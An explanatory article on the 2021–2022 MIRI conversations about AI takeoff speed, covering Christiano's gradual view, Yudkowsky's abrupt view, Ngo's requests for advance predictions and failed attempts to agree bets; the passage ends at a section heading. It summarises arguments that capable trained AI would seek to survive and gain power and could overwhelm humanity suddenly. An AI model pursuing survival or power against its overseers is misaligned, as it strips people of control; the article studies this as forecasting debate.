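# Demands for bets and near-term predictions in the 2021–2022 MIRI debates on AI takeoff

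## The conversations and the two views of AI progress

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are twelve chat transcripts in which AI researchers argued about how hard it will be to keep very capable AI under control, and how suddenly such AI will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published them between November 2021 and the end of February 2022. Yudkowsky takes part in all twelve. He holds that an AI system may become overwhelmingly powerful within days or months, with few earlier signs in the economy. Several of the others expected a more gradual change. They kept asking him what his view predicts will happen before then, and they offered to bet. Few bets resulted. The best known is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, and was settled in 2025.

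Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the whole range of problems people can. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it.

### Participants and format

Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the talks between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, and his colleague Rob Bensinger edited and posted the series. Most of the other participants worked outside MIRI. The series page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Ngo, who had by then joined OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Beth Barnes took part more briefly.

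The exchanges ran on Discord, a chat service, in private channels that MIRI had set up. According to the preface to the first log, by Ngo and Yudkowsky, the transcripts are a complete record of those channels. The editors fixed typos, moved some messages for clarity and removed a few names. The first log appeared on 15 November 2021, while the last conversations were still going on, and readers could comment under each one. The final log, Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, reached MIRI's own blog on 2 March 2022 and announced an open question session to close the series. MIRI's index gives the dates of the chats themselves, all in 2021:

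- Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty: 5–12 September
- Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains: 14 September
- Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds": 14–15 September
- Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition: 18–20 September
- Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress: 20–21 September
- Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress: 21–22 September
- More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress: 22–24 September
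- Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism: 23 September – 2 October
- Ngo's view on alignment difficulty: 25 September
- Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts: 4 October
- Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence: 19 October – 27 November
- Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures: 6–14 November

("Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.)

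The participants were typing to each other, often late in the day, so not every line is a considered position. In the central exchange on takeoff, on 14 September, Yudkowsky spent about four and a half hours posting reactions to an essay of Christiano's as he read it. Near the end of this commentary, he wrote that he was tired and had no energy left for calm arguments. Christiano joined at 10:15 that night, and the two continued until after midnight.

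### The gradual view

The essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) states its main prediction in terms of gross world product (GWP), the yearly output of the world economy. Christiano expects a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Alexander's (2022) *Yudkowsky contra Christiano on AI takeoff speeds*, a long summary of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only compared with the fast one. Christiano rules out, or at least thinks unlikely, a jump from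 today's growth straight to 100% a year with no years of 19% growth in between.

He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That system would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. If so, signs of the change should appear in the economy beforehand. Investment incentives also support this conclusion. If it makes sense to raise some sum today to train a world-changing system, then half that sum would have bought someone a very profitable system six months ago.

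In the chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI research itself. In his scenario, AI at some point makes the whole research field, people included, twice as productive. Perhaps six months later it doubles the field's productivity again, and again three months after that. If the doublings take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, they add up to only two years, so his scenario also ends in explosive progress. But he argued that slower improvement would come first. If some system could achieve runaway improvement in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to do it.

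Christiano holds this view with some reserve: Alexander reports that he still gives fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

### The abrupt view

Yudkowsky told Christiano that he mostly accepted the first step, since people can nearly always find a precursor in hindsight. He noted that a nuclear reactor that almost worked existed one hour before the first self-sustaining reactor ran in Chicago. But he called the second step "a massively invalid reasoning step".

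In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds are presumably for effect, but he is serious about the steady growth and abrupt end. He said he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI transforming the solar system within days counts as the latter. But he objected to the criterion's wording, which he thought did little to convey what his side believes.

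Part of his reason concerns the economy more than AI. He argues that regulation and slow adoption hold back growth, so better technology often changes little. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes to getting permission to sell it. A company might build an AI that can drive a car perfectly, and the world might end before any regulator approves the car. An AI strong enough to act without permission would not face this delay, so world output would stay on trend through many real advances until such an AI arrived.

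The rest of his case is about how intelligence works. In a note to the first log, he asked readers not to treat any of his arguments as the main one, because the arguments he makes depend on where the other person gets stuck. He relied heavily on two examples to argue against Christiano's essay.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet they can also design nuclear plants. Because natural selection adds genes a few at a time, he reasons that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a huge number of new domains at once. He calls this hypothesised mechanism the core of generality. AI research might come across such a core before narrower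 AI has had time to double the economy.

Christiano had tried to answer this in the essay. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so large gains in those abilities could go unused until selection happened to favour them. AI developers, however, want useful systems and will take such gains as soon as they can. Alexander compares the chimpanzee case to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to open a sales department. Sales jump overnight when it finally opens one, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why the human case might not repeat itself but gives no reason to expect a smooth curve. The example does seem to show that a small design change *can* yield very wide ability, but it seems to show little else. Alexander ended up thinking that nobody should put much weight on it.

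The other example is the nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. Each neutron in a pile can split an atom and release more neutrons. The builders control the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in the present generation. A pile that starts with *N* neutrons has *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. If it starts with a thousand neutrons and *k* is 0.999, the reaction has died out after ten thousand generations, but if *k* is 1.001, about 0.2 percent higher, there are about 22 million neutrons.

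Yudkowsky raised this as an objection to the essay's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Progress dies out if each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, but compounds if the average is slightly more than one. A mediocre self-improver would then still come first, as Christiano says, but perhaps only a month or an hour before a great one.

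Christiano replied in the chat that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He asked why, if people take about a year to double the quality of AI systems, AI would take over the work only when its own doubling time had fallen to ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress at all, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be.

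Whether progress counts as sudden depends on how it is measured. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a stated measure well above the extrapolation of its past trend. It gives the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, so if a measure normally rises by one point a year and an invention adds ten points at once, that is roughly a ten-year jump. By this definition, a technology can be continuous on one measure and discontinuous on another. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump around AGI convincing, though it calls the question open.

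Alexander sets out the dispute's practical consequences. In a gradual takeoff, people see the danger growing, test weaker systems and involve governments, and no single actor controls the outcome. In an abrupt takeoff, the safety work has to be finished beforehand, without trial and error, and it matters enormously who builds the first such system.

### Why anyone would ask for bets

Yudkowsky disagreed with the essay and wrote in his commentary that it persuades the kind of reader whom recent AI breakthroughs had caught "flatfooted". He traced its reasoning to the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated him on the same subject in 2008 and argued for gradual change over decades. Yudkowsky held that events since then had gone even further against Hanson's view than he had expected.

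Christiano objected to the form of this claim. He told Yudkowsky that to say a development took other people by surprise, "you need to be making some kind of prediction". He thought Yudkowsky's view had done badly over 2015–2020 and offered bets about 2025.

Both men had a point about hindsight, as their readings of Codex show. Codex, OpenAI's program for writing computer code, was new in 2021. Yudkowsky saw a tool that had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, while Christiano saw models that improve steadily with size and a first version that was almost useless. Nobody disputed the facts about Codex, but neither man had written down beforehand what he expected, so each could fit it to his theory, which is called retrodiction. Yudkowsky warned of this too, guaranteeing that after any abrupt takeoff, someone could look back over the development history and "nod wisely"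 at the precursors.

Christiano acknowledged that this applied to him too. In a comment under the published log, he wrote that he constantly sees apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's view but sees more evidence against it. He might be wrong about the balance, either because of hindsight bias or because he cannot work out what Yudkowsky's view would have predicted. Making bets in advance would correct for both problems.

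A bet is one way to put a prediction on record, but stating probabilities works nearly as well. The standard way to compare two people's predictions afterwards is to take the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance that some AI system will pass a certain test by the end of next year, and Ben gives 40%. If a system passes, the ratio is 80/40 = 2, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Anna's view by two to one. A factor of two is one bit of evidence. If no system passes, the comparison uses the probabilities of failure, which are 20% for Anna and 60% for Ben, so the ratio is three to one in Ben's favour, or about 1.6 bits.

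Neither result is strong evidence on its own, since Anna could have a poor theory and good luck. But if the questions are independent, the ratios multiply and the bits add up, so ten results of one bit each would give odds of about a thousand to one. The method also penalises vagueness. A forecaster who spreads belief evenly over ten possible outcomes gives 10% to whichever one occurs, and loses by five to one to a rival who gave it 50%.

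Yudkowsky informally kept track of evidence for and against his own view. In October 2021, he posted a link in the chat with Christiano, describing it as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer".

None of this works when the two forecasts agree. If Anna and Ben both say 90%, the ratio is one and the result doesn't show which of them to trust. Yudkowsky thought this was much of the trouble between him and Christiano, since both knew the forecasting literature and both would predict the near future by extending current trends in a straight line. Christiano doubted this but accepted that it was possible. If it was true, he answered, Yudkowsky should not come back in five years and claim that the world had looked as he predicted.

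## Richard Ngo asks what the theory of intelligence predicts in advance

On 14 September 2021, hours before Christiano joined the argument, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether the theory of intelligence behind his pessimism had ever produced a new prediction that turned out to be true. This was a more basic question than Christiano's later request for forecasts about the next few years of AI. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it for about fifty minutes in the early afternoon without settling it, and returned to it in the comments after MIRI published the log in November.

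### Expected utility and consequentialism

The theory is expected utility theory, a standard account of rational choice. An agent gives each possible outcome *o* a number *u*(*o*) for how much it wants that outcome, and judges the probability *p*(*o*|*a*) of each outcome under each action *a*. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *p*(*o*|*a*) × *u*(*o*) over all outcomes. An agent offered either a 50% chance of something worth 10 or a 90% chance of something worth 6 takes the second, because its expected utility is 5.4 and the first's is 5.

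The usual argument for the theory is that other people can exploit anyone who breaks its rules. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay 10p each time to swap his drink for one he likes better. After three swaps he has his original drink back and has lost 30p. Yudkowsky thought that Ngo might have to work through a few dozen cases like this to understand the concept as Yudkowsky did.

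He applies it far more widely than economists do. He counts any mind that steers towards some outcomes by comparing possible paths through time as doing a version of it, even if the mind doesn't think in numbers or know that it is weighing anything. He calls this consequentialism. Shah summarised the case, which Ngo and Yudkowsky had debated, that it leads to disaster. On this argument, developers will keep selecting for AI that does more impressive things. The simplest way to make plans that change the world is to forecast consequences and search for routes around obstacles, so developers will end up with systems that do this. Their selection does not determine the goals of the plans, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and gain power.

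Ngo agreed that a strongly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but he doubted that this abstraction reveals as much as Yudkowsky thinks about the systems people will build on the way there. His precedent was Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky argued that AI would progress quickly by improving itself. AI then advanced quickly because companies trained it with far more computing power. Yudkowsky said he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that such an argument tacitly assumes nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant, and that it is simply incorrect if that assumption is false. Yudkowsky accepted this but insisted that he had only ever meant self-improvement to explain how AI gets far *beyond* human level.

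### Ngo's request and Yudkowsky's answers

Ngo expected a deep theory to "shed light in all sorts of unexpected places". He argued that if expected utility was as fundamental as Yudkowsky believed, people should have used it to predict things they did not already know. He asked whether there were examples in economics.

Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as better evidence than anything in economics, since evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna and the same brains got people to the moon. Ngo said he was asking about successful predictions. Yudkowsky answered that the theory has few, because common sense had usually reached the same conclusions first. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic who is told that this includes orgasms will say he already knew that. But organisms might have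 craved rolling down hills instead, and Yudkowsky thinks the sceptic has missed very strong evidence because it is too familiar. Ngo did not dispute the example, but replied that evolution has also led people to plenty of novel predictions. He added that many people have misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it is very hard to judge who has done so without advance predictions.

When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky made one advance prediction. He said that a large AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on paths through time, and roughly multiply the two to divide its resources between competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021, and Ngo asked again for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky then said that people will want some things more than others and will act on what they think likely. He added that if a regulation stops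 somebody from making money one way, that person will look for a way around it. Ngo replied that any theory can be made to fit facts like these. Yudkowsky said this was false of any theory from which people validly derive predictions. But, as Ngo pointed out, they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions validly.

Ngo accepted that probability is a deep theory and gave the central limit theorem as a source of novel predictions. The theorem says that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual quantities are distributed. A pollster can use it to work out, before asking anyone, that a random sample of 1,000 voters will usually land within about three points of the truth. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, including the optimal stopping rules for when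 a searcher should stop looking and take the best offer. He thought this claim was easy to make and not very relevant to AGI. Ngo came closest that afternoon to accepting these examples, calling them better than nothing but "still fairly unsatisfying" because they seemed to him to rest on shallower properties of the theory.

### Perpetual motion and the forest

In this exchange, Yudkowsky disclaimed the authority of physics for his theory. If the matter were one of thermodynamics, he said, there would be no debate: he would tell the other person that the design was a perpetual-motion machine and that nobody can build one. He reserves very strong confidence for detailed formal theories that have made correct advance predictions. In other cases, he says that "it sure looks like X" and watches for a miracle, by which he means a favourable surprise that his model does not expect.

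Yudkowsky objected that Ngo seemed to want him to stop reasoning about AGI because he lacked an experimentally confirmed theory. He compared his position to that of a man lost in a forest without a map, who still tries to work out which way is north but walks with less confidence than he would with one. On AGI, Yudkowsky counted only two major data points, natural selection and human beings, and everyone has already seen both. He thought people could either reason carefully about what theories imply for those two, or claim to be too humble to try and then rely on some other theory without admitting it.

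Ngo said that he had never recommended helplessness. He argued that smarter people than either of them had badly overestimated how well an elegant theory fitted old data, and that falsifiable prediction is "approximately the only reliable way" to avoid that mistake. He said he could have understood someone who called the lack of predictions a real weakness and a pity. Yudkowsky did say that he would love to have such predictions, and that he would also like ten billion dollars.

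It is unclear how much lacking a map lowered Yudkowsky's confidence. Earlier that day, Ngo had asked him for the probability that a miracle saves humanity, and Yudkowsky would say only that it was below 10%. He attributed much of his pessimism to how badly prepared people are to use a miracle if one comes, so the figure doesn't directly measure his trust in the theory, but it leaves little room for the theory to be wrong in a helpful way.

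He also mentioned political superforecasters, who make well-calibrated predictions about murky questions, often with no articulated theory. This example seems to help Ngo more than him. People trust superforecasters even without a theory because the forecasters wrote down hundreds of probabilities in advance and somebody scored them, which is the kind of record Ngo was asking for.

Soares, as moderator, thought Ngo and Yudkowsky were going in a circle and partly talking past each other. He suggested that their underlying disagreement was about "what sorts of conclusions one is licensed to draw from what sorts of observations", which might be why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated on a few outcomes and Ngo's were not. He proposed that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would find that harder than usual, because he finds "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, and they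 moved on.

### When a known fact counts as much as a forecast

Yudkowsky has a point about the arithmetic. The probability ratio that measures the strength of a piece of evidence does not depend on when anyone learned the fact. The classic case is the orbit of Mercury, which shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for over fifty years when Einstein derived the figure from general relativity in 1915, and physicists rightly took this retrodiction as powerful support for his theory.

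But Einstein had no constant he could adjust to make the answer come out right, and anyone who knew the mathematics could repeat the derivation. The rival theory also gave a definite and different number. Yudkowsky's everyday examples lack these features. Nearly every account of human beings, including common sense, implies that people almost certainly want some things more than others, so observing that they do doesn't favour any of these accounts over the rest.

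The Apollo example is better, since it is surprising that brains that evolved on the savanna can reach the moon. But it is a single case, and other explanations fit it. Ngo offers one in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a write-up he shared eleven days after the conversation. He doubts that the brain's basic algorithms changed much after humans and chimpanzees diverged, because the brains are so similar and the time was short. On his account, a range of small adaptations directed general intelligence toward useful skills, and culture that accumulated over generations explains most of the remaining difference. AI systems train on human culture from the start, so he would not expect them to make a similar sudden gain. The moon landing is about as likely on this account as on Yudkowsky's, but the two accounts lead to different predictions about AI.

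Ngo held his own view to the same standard. In the write-up he argues that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum, and that this view fits the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's does. But he admits that his advocacy "loses points for being post-hoc", because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before OpenAI's GPT language models appeared.

Yudkowsky is probably right that a perfect reasoner could do without advance predictions. But Ngo could not inspect Yudkowsky's reasoning. He had a conclusion, a few familiar facts, and Yudkowsky's word that the conclusion followed from the facts. A forecast would have given him a way to test both the theory and Yudkowsky's judgment.

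### The argument in the comments

Yudkowsky replied most fully below the published log. He thought Ngo was judging two different kinds of idea by the same standard. Newtonian gravity is a claim about the world, and it led astronomers to Neptune. Probability theory is a body of valid reasoning, like arithmetic, and nobody should expect to discover a planet with it. He compared demanding an impressive prediction from probability theory to asking Newton for some valuable object that calculus had produced, as if calculus were alchemy, before letting him use it on the planets. He thought the question should instead be how anyone knows that the real thing "ends up looking like it's close to the abstraction".

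This is a good reply to the demand as Ngo first put it, but he later restated the demand. He said he had a more basic question, whether the abstraction makes sense at all. Yudkowsky has it in his head and Ngo does not, so when Yudkowsky says that some fact follows from consequentialism, Ngo is in much the same position as when the financier George Soros says that something follows from his theory of reflexivity. The concept may be too loosely defined to predict anything. A full explanation would be the best solution, but since that had proved difficult, Ngo's "backup plan was to ask for impressive advance predictions", which he doubted Soros could supply. He compared this to asking people to bet, as a way to tell real predictions from stories made up afterwards.

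A commenter called dxu, siding with Yudkowsky, argued that people who understand some theories well enough can no longer coherently imagine them being false. dxu's example was conservation of energy, which follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, so nobody who has seen the proof can picture a universe just like ours without it. In dxu's view, a critic of such a theory has to show exactly where it fails to apply to AI, and complaining about missing predictions is an attempt to avoid that work. Ngo thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong person. By the same rule, he would have to accept the deep theories that other people have offered linking AGI to capitalism or to symbolic logic. He compared being asked how expected utility is wrong about AI to being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, given that money flows. He called the comparison an exaggeration, because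 he does think there is something very important in consequentialism.

Mathematicians have proved theorems about expected utility, as they have about energy, but the expected utility theorems concern agents that meet certain conditions. They can't establish whether developers will train an AI that comes close to meeting those conditions. Yudkowsky was right to ask how close the real thing is to the abstraction, but he had not answered in a form that Ngo could check.

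Another commenter, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, made the best attempt at an advance prediction, which was about bacteria. A cell can often turn substance A into B and also B into A, which is useful when supplies vary. Wentworth predicted that at any given time one can assign values to all the substances in the cell, including its energy carriers, so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

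For example, this rules out a cell running both A → B and B → A when each conversion uses up one unit of energy, worth 1. The cell should run A → B only if B is worth at least 1 more than A, and B → A only if A is worth at least 1 more than B. Both conditions cannot hold, so the cell should shut down at least one of the conversions. A cell that ran both would be like the man with the drinks, using up resources to end up where it started.

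Wentworth said that he had seen no data on whether this holds. He also granted that it is "quite trivial" to somebody who understands the theory, since it only means that organisms do not waste resources. Natural selection leads to the same expectation without the concept of utility, so a successful prediction would be little evidence for Yudkowsky's view in particular. A commenter named adamShimi worried that a failed prediction might not count against the theory either, because Wentworth had said that an exception would probably reveal some useful function that biologists had overlooked. Another commenter, Vaniver, defended this reasoning by comparing it to thermodynamics, where a physicist who finds an engine that seems too efficient first looks for a hidden source of energy. Wentworth then said that if biologists investigated an exception and found no hidden function, that would be a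 very big strike against the theory.

Ngo called this a very useful example of an advance prediction, and thought that collecting more was one of the most promising ways to close the gap between Yudkowsky's understanding of consequentialism and other people's. Another reader asked whether he would count the successes of reinforcement learning, which trains systems to maximize expected reward. Ngo found the suggestion helpful but said he would need to think much more before deciding how far it supported Yudkowsky's use of the theory.

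### What a forecast could have looked like in 2021

Yudkowsky's prediction about large trained AIs was close to testable. A researcher could take a series of AI agents of increasing ability, none of them trained to be consistent, offer each one a long run of trades, and count how often it pays for a sequence of trades that leaves it with what it started with. If the theory describes such systems, the count should fall as the agents get better at unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky might have put 80% on the count falling by half between two named generations of agents. Someone who expected AI to remain a collection of separate skills for a long time might have said 40%. A fall by half would then have been one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour.

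He could have objected that his claim covers only AI that already solves lots of novel problems, and that the agents of 2021 did not qualify. That would be consistent, but it would mean that neither a pass nor a fail could count as evidence about his claim. Even a clear success would have left open whether the agents' consistent preferences were dangerous.

Later that afternoon, Ngo tried again to get concrete expectations by asking which technologies Yudkowsky expected before AGI kills everyone. Yudkowsky called this incredibly hard to predict. In 2014 he had not foreseen that computers would soon beat the best human players at Go, though in principle he might have. When asked for a rough guess, he said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that hold impressively humanlike conversations, since a developer can release those without the agreement of regulators or large companies.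 Ngo had expected something more advanced. Yudkowsky also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialise self-driving cars. Two months later he added a note saying that this was incautious and that he "would very tentatively guess" it.

Ngo then reversed the question and asked for the least impressive technology that Yudkowsky's model strongly rules out before the end. Soares tried to help by paraphrasing Yudkowsky's view as confidence that humanity will not spend long with AI that falls between today's pattern-memorisers and dangerous planners. Yudkowsky would not commit even to that, saying "that's... allowed? I don't get to yell at reality if that happens?" He did rule out an AI that builds a system able to make two strawberries, identical down to the cells but not the molecules, and puts them on a plate without the world ending. Ngo found this useful and said it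 seemed "a pretty reasonable bar".

Yudkowsky's claim about the strawberries is a real prediction, and Ngo accepted it as an answer to his question, but it is of little use for comparing their views. Yudkowsky was wrong if somebody makes the strawberries and the world carries on, but he gains almost nothing if nobody makes them, because Ngo never said that anyone soon would.

Yudkowsky stated other limits only because Ngo guessed at them. In his September write-up, Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still falling short of AGI, and he supposed that Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky answered in the margin that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make. He also allowed that AI might pass restricted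 versions of the Turing test, but not an unrestricted one. Ngo had by then questioned him for many hours and still could not reliably tell what the theory ruled out, which lends some support to his complaint that it was hard to derive anything from it.

In the same margin, Yudkowsky wrote that he had a more detailed picture of what current AI lacked but would not publish it, because a correct list of the missing abilities would help people build AGI. If he believes this, he has a good reason to keep quiet, but outsiders then cannot check the part of his model most likely to yield sharp forecasts. When he and Ngo next talked, on 4 October, one of Ngo's first questions was how to proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to explain his model directly.

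Near the end of the September conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had ever thought to demand detailed predictions from Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, much of which explains why its theories should *not* be expected to fit the known facts of human evolution. He suspected that people make this kind of criticism very selectively. The charge is partly fair, since Ngo had told him that morning that he found Christiano's arguments strong, and had not mentioned what they predict. But the essay does predict the order in which the doublings of world output should come, so a reader knows what would count against it.

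Ngo said at the end of that conversation that he had not yet changed his mind much, but expected to shift somewhat after thinking over Yudkowsky's views. In the November comments he still held that expected utility would have to be far more than a useful lens to support the conclusions Yudkowsky draws from it, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that it was. In March 2024, writing as ricraz in *ricraz's Shortform*, he criticised supporters of shard theory, who hold that a trained mind's values are a collection of separately learned drives, or shards. Ngo thought they were so determined to rebut the picture of AI as a rational maximiser of expected utility that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from such collections.

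## Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

Ngo had asked whether Yudkowsky's theory had ever predicted anything. When Christiano joined the chat that night, he wanted forecasts about the next few years of AI that he and Yudkowsky could bet on. Yudkowsky had mentioned readers who were surprised by AI breakthroughs, and Christiano took this as a claim about forecasting. An event can surprise one person more than another only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. If Yudkowsky's view had done better on past events, it should also give different probabilities for some future events, and Christiano asked for them.

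Christiano said in Yudkowsky and Christiano that he wanted bets about 2025 on record mostly so that people could tell more easily, looking back, whether the results supported Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano had misjudged his views, but said he was "always happy to hear about anything concrete" and asked where they would disagree about 2025.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

Christiano started by saying that he expected AI to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. He read Yudkowsky as implying a quick jump from far below people to far above them. Yudkowsky asked Christiano for his ten-year predictions. Christiano said that AI's output in any given domain would rise gradually until it matched human output, and that AI would then take about a year, not weeks, to double its impact.

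Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano thought in different languages. His more confident statements were about AI well past the human level, and he compared reaching that stage to leaving the atmosphere and its turbulence. He thought minds near the human level could do all sorts of strange things, and he did not claim to know which. So the years Christiano wanted to bet on were the ones Yudkowsky was least willing to make definite predictions about.

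Christiano then turned to a milestone in his own scenario, the point at which AI makes the whole research field twice as productive. Yudkowsky tested the wording with awkward cases. In one, a narrow program lays out a new chip, and researchers using the chip write a paper in one month instead of two. In another, AI speeds up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the output of the entire field, with whatever bottlenecks occur in practice. If human gatekeepers always kept that output below double, he said, "I will have been wrong".

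They could not turn this into a bet because Yudkowsky denied that anyone can measure how fast AI research goes. Christiano offered two measures that he expected Yudkowsky to dislike. The first was how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. If a task takes a hundred machines one year and fifty the next, the halving time is a year. The second was how quickly the quality of AI's output, or the revenue from it, rises while spending stays the same. Yudkowsky said the first would be cool to measure but had no obvious bearing on anything important. Christiano suggested tracking Elo, a rating based on a player's results, for the board game Go, but Yudkowsky had no strong prediction about that either. He had a rough feeling that something had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, and joked that he could not tell a sceptic what it was.

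Yudkowsky's doubt is reasonable, since no single scale covers all of AI, and Christiano agreed later that night that combining many tasks into one measure might be the hard part. But a bet does not need a general measure. The two men could have bet on any of Christiano's narrow measures if they had given different numbers for it, but Yudkowsky had no numbers to give.

The exchange was tense at times. Christiano wrote that he could not tell whether Yudkowsky was failing to understand him, not trying to, or being annoying for effect. Yudkowsky replied that he knew he was not describing Christiano's real view, but did not know what that view was or what it concretely predicted.

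### What each man would rule out

Yudkowsky next asked what would happen to Christiano's prediction if everything fell apart in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said he would have been wrong if 2025 brought a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output, but not if things merely felt crazy, which for him included AI research budgets in the trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled out such budgets, but he hoped to bet on something earlier and asked what Christiano's view ruled out before then.

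Christiano had trouble answering because he did not know what view to contrast his own with. As he understood it, Yudkowsky expected crazy things at the end and nothing crazy beforehand. He suggested that Yudkowsky ought to expect AI to jump quickly to superhuman performance in lots of domains, and some products to go from no value to massive value. But Yudkowsky thought regulation would stop most products from earning much, however good they were. Christiano found it improbable that every country would hold back factories, robots and power lines, and wondered whether this could give them some shorter-term predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world already rejects open borders, so governments do make the same mistakes everywhere. Neither named a country, an industry or a date.

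They came closer to a bet when they discussed AI that does AI research. Yudkowsky said that AI doing *all* of it sounded like something that "happens after the end of the world, hence doesn't happen". Christiano was pleased, because he expected AI to automate the work gradually before the end. The two claims are not quite opposites, since AI could do much of the research without doing all of it. They might have agreed on a share of the research to bet on, but Yudkowsky did not want to sound definite before he understood what the phrase meant. Christiano conceded that if Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a speed of progress, it would be hard to say what automating progress means.

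They also disagreed about prototypes. Yudkowsky could easily imagine that the decisive system would be a strange, powerful prototype whose earlier versions had not been useful enough for anyone to adopt widely. Christiano thought that if prototypes like this can end the world, lesser ones should already have jumped from doing nothing to doing something important. Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was an example of such a jump. Christiano did not know what the program was worth but guessed not much.

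Christiano did offer a rule. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than was spent on it, although even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it went well. In the November comments, he said it would not surprise him much if a technology that cost $1 billion a year to develop suddenly earned $1 billion a year, but it would if somebody spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year. The rule clearly excluded such a jump in income, but it gave Yudkowsky little to bet on. He also doubted that one would come before the end, because he expected regulators to get in the way.

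The next day Yudkowsky restated his understanding of Christiano's view, which was that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. He thought this assumed that everybody already knows which research will prove valuable. He noted that the Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most of the money for travelling machines was going elsewhere. He allowed that AI might be an exception, with many firms pursuing the same obvious path, but did not accept this as the default. An observer could settle this disagreement only after learning which path was the key one, and on Yudkowsky's view that may be too late.

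Yudkowsky also suggested a bet on coding tools in which Christiano would predict how they would develop and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted a threshold instead, with one of them betting on more and the other on less. Only big jumps in value would surprise him more than they surprised Yudkowsky, but under Yudkowsky's terms Christiano would also lose if a product failed. Yudkowsky then suggested excluding stagnation, so that Christiano would win if income from the tools rose along a smooth exponential curve and Yudkowsky would win if it looked "jumpier". Yudkowsky asked how they could quantify that, but they turned to whether income was a fair measure and never worked out how. He had also warned that it would be hard to persuade him to bet on the future, because the future is notoriously hard to predict.

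### The rule of credit

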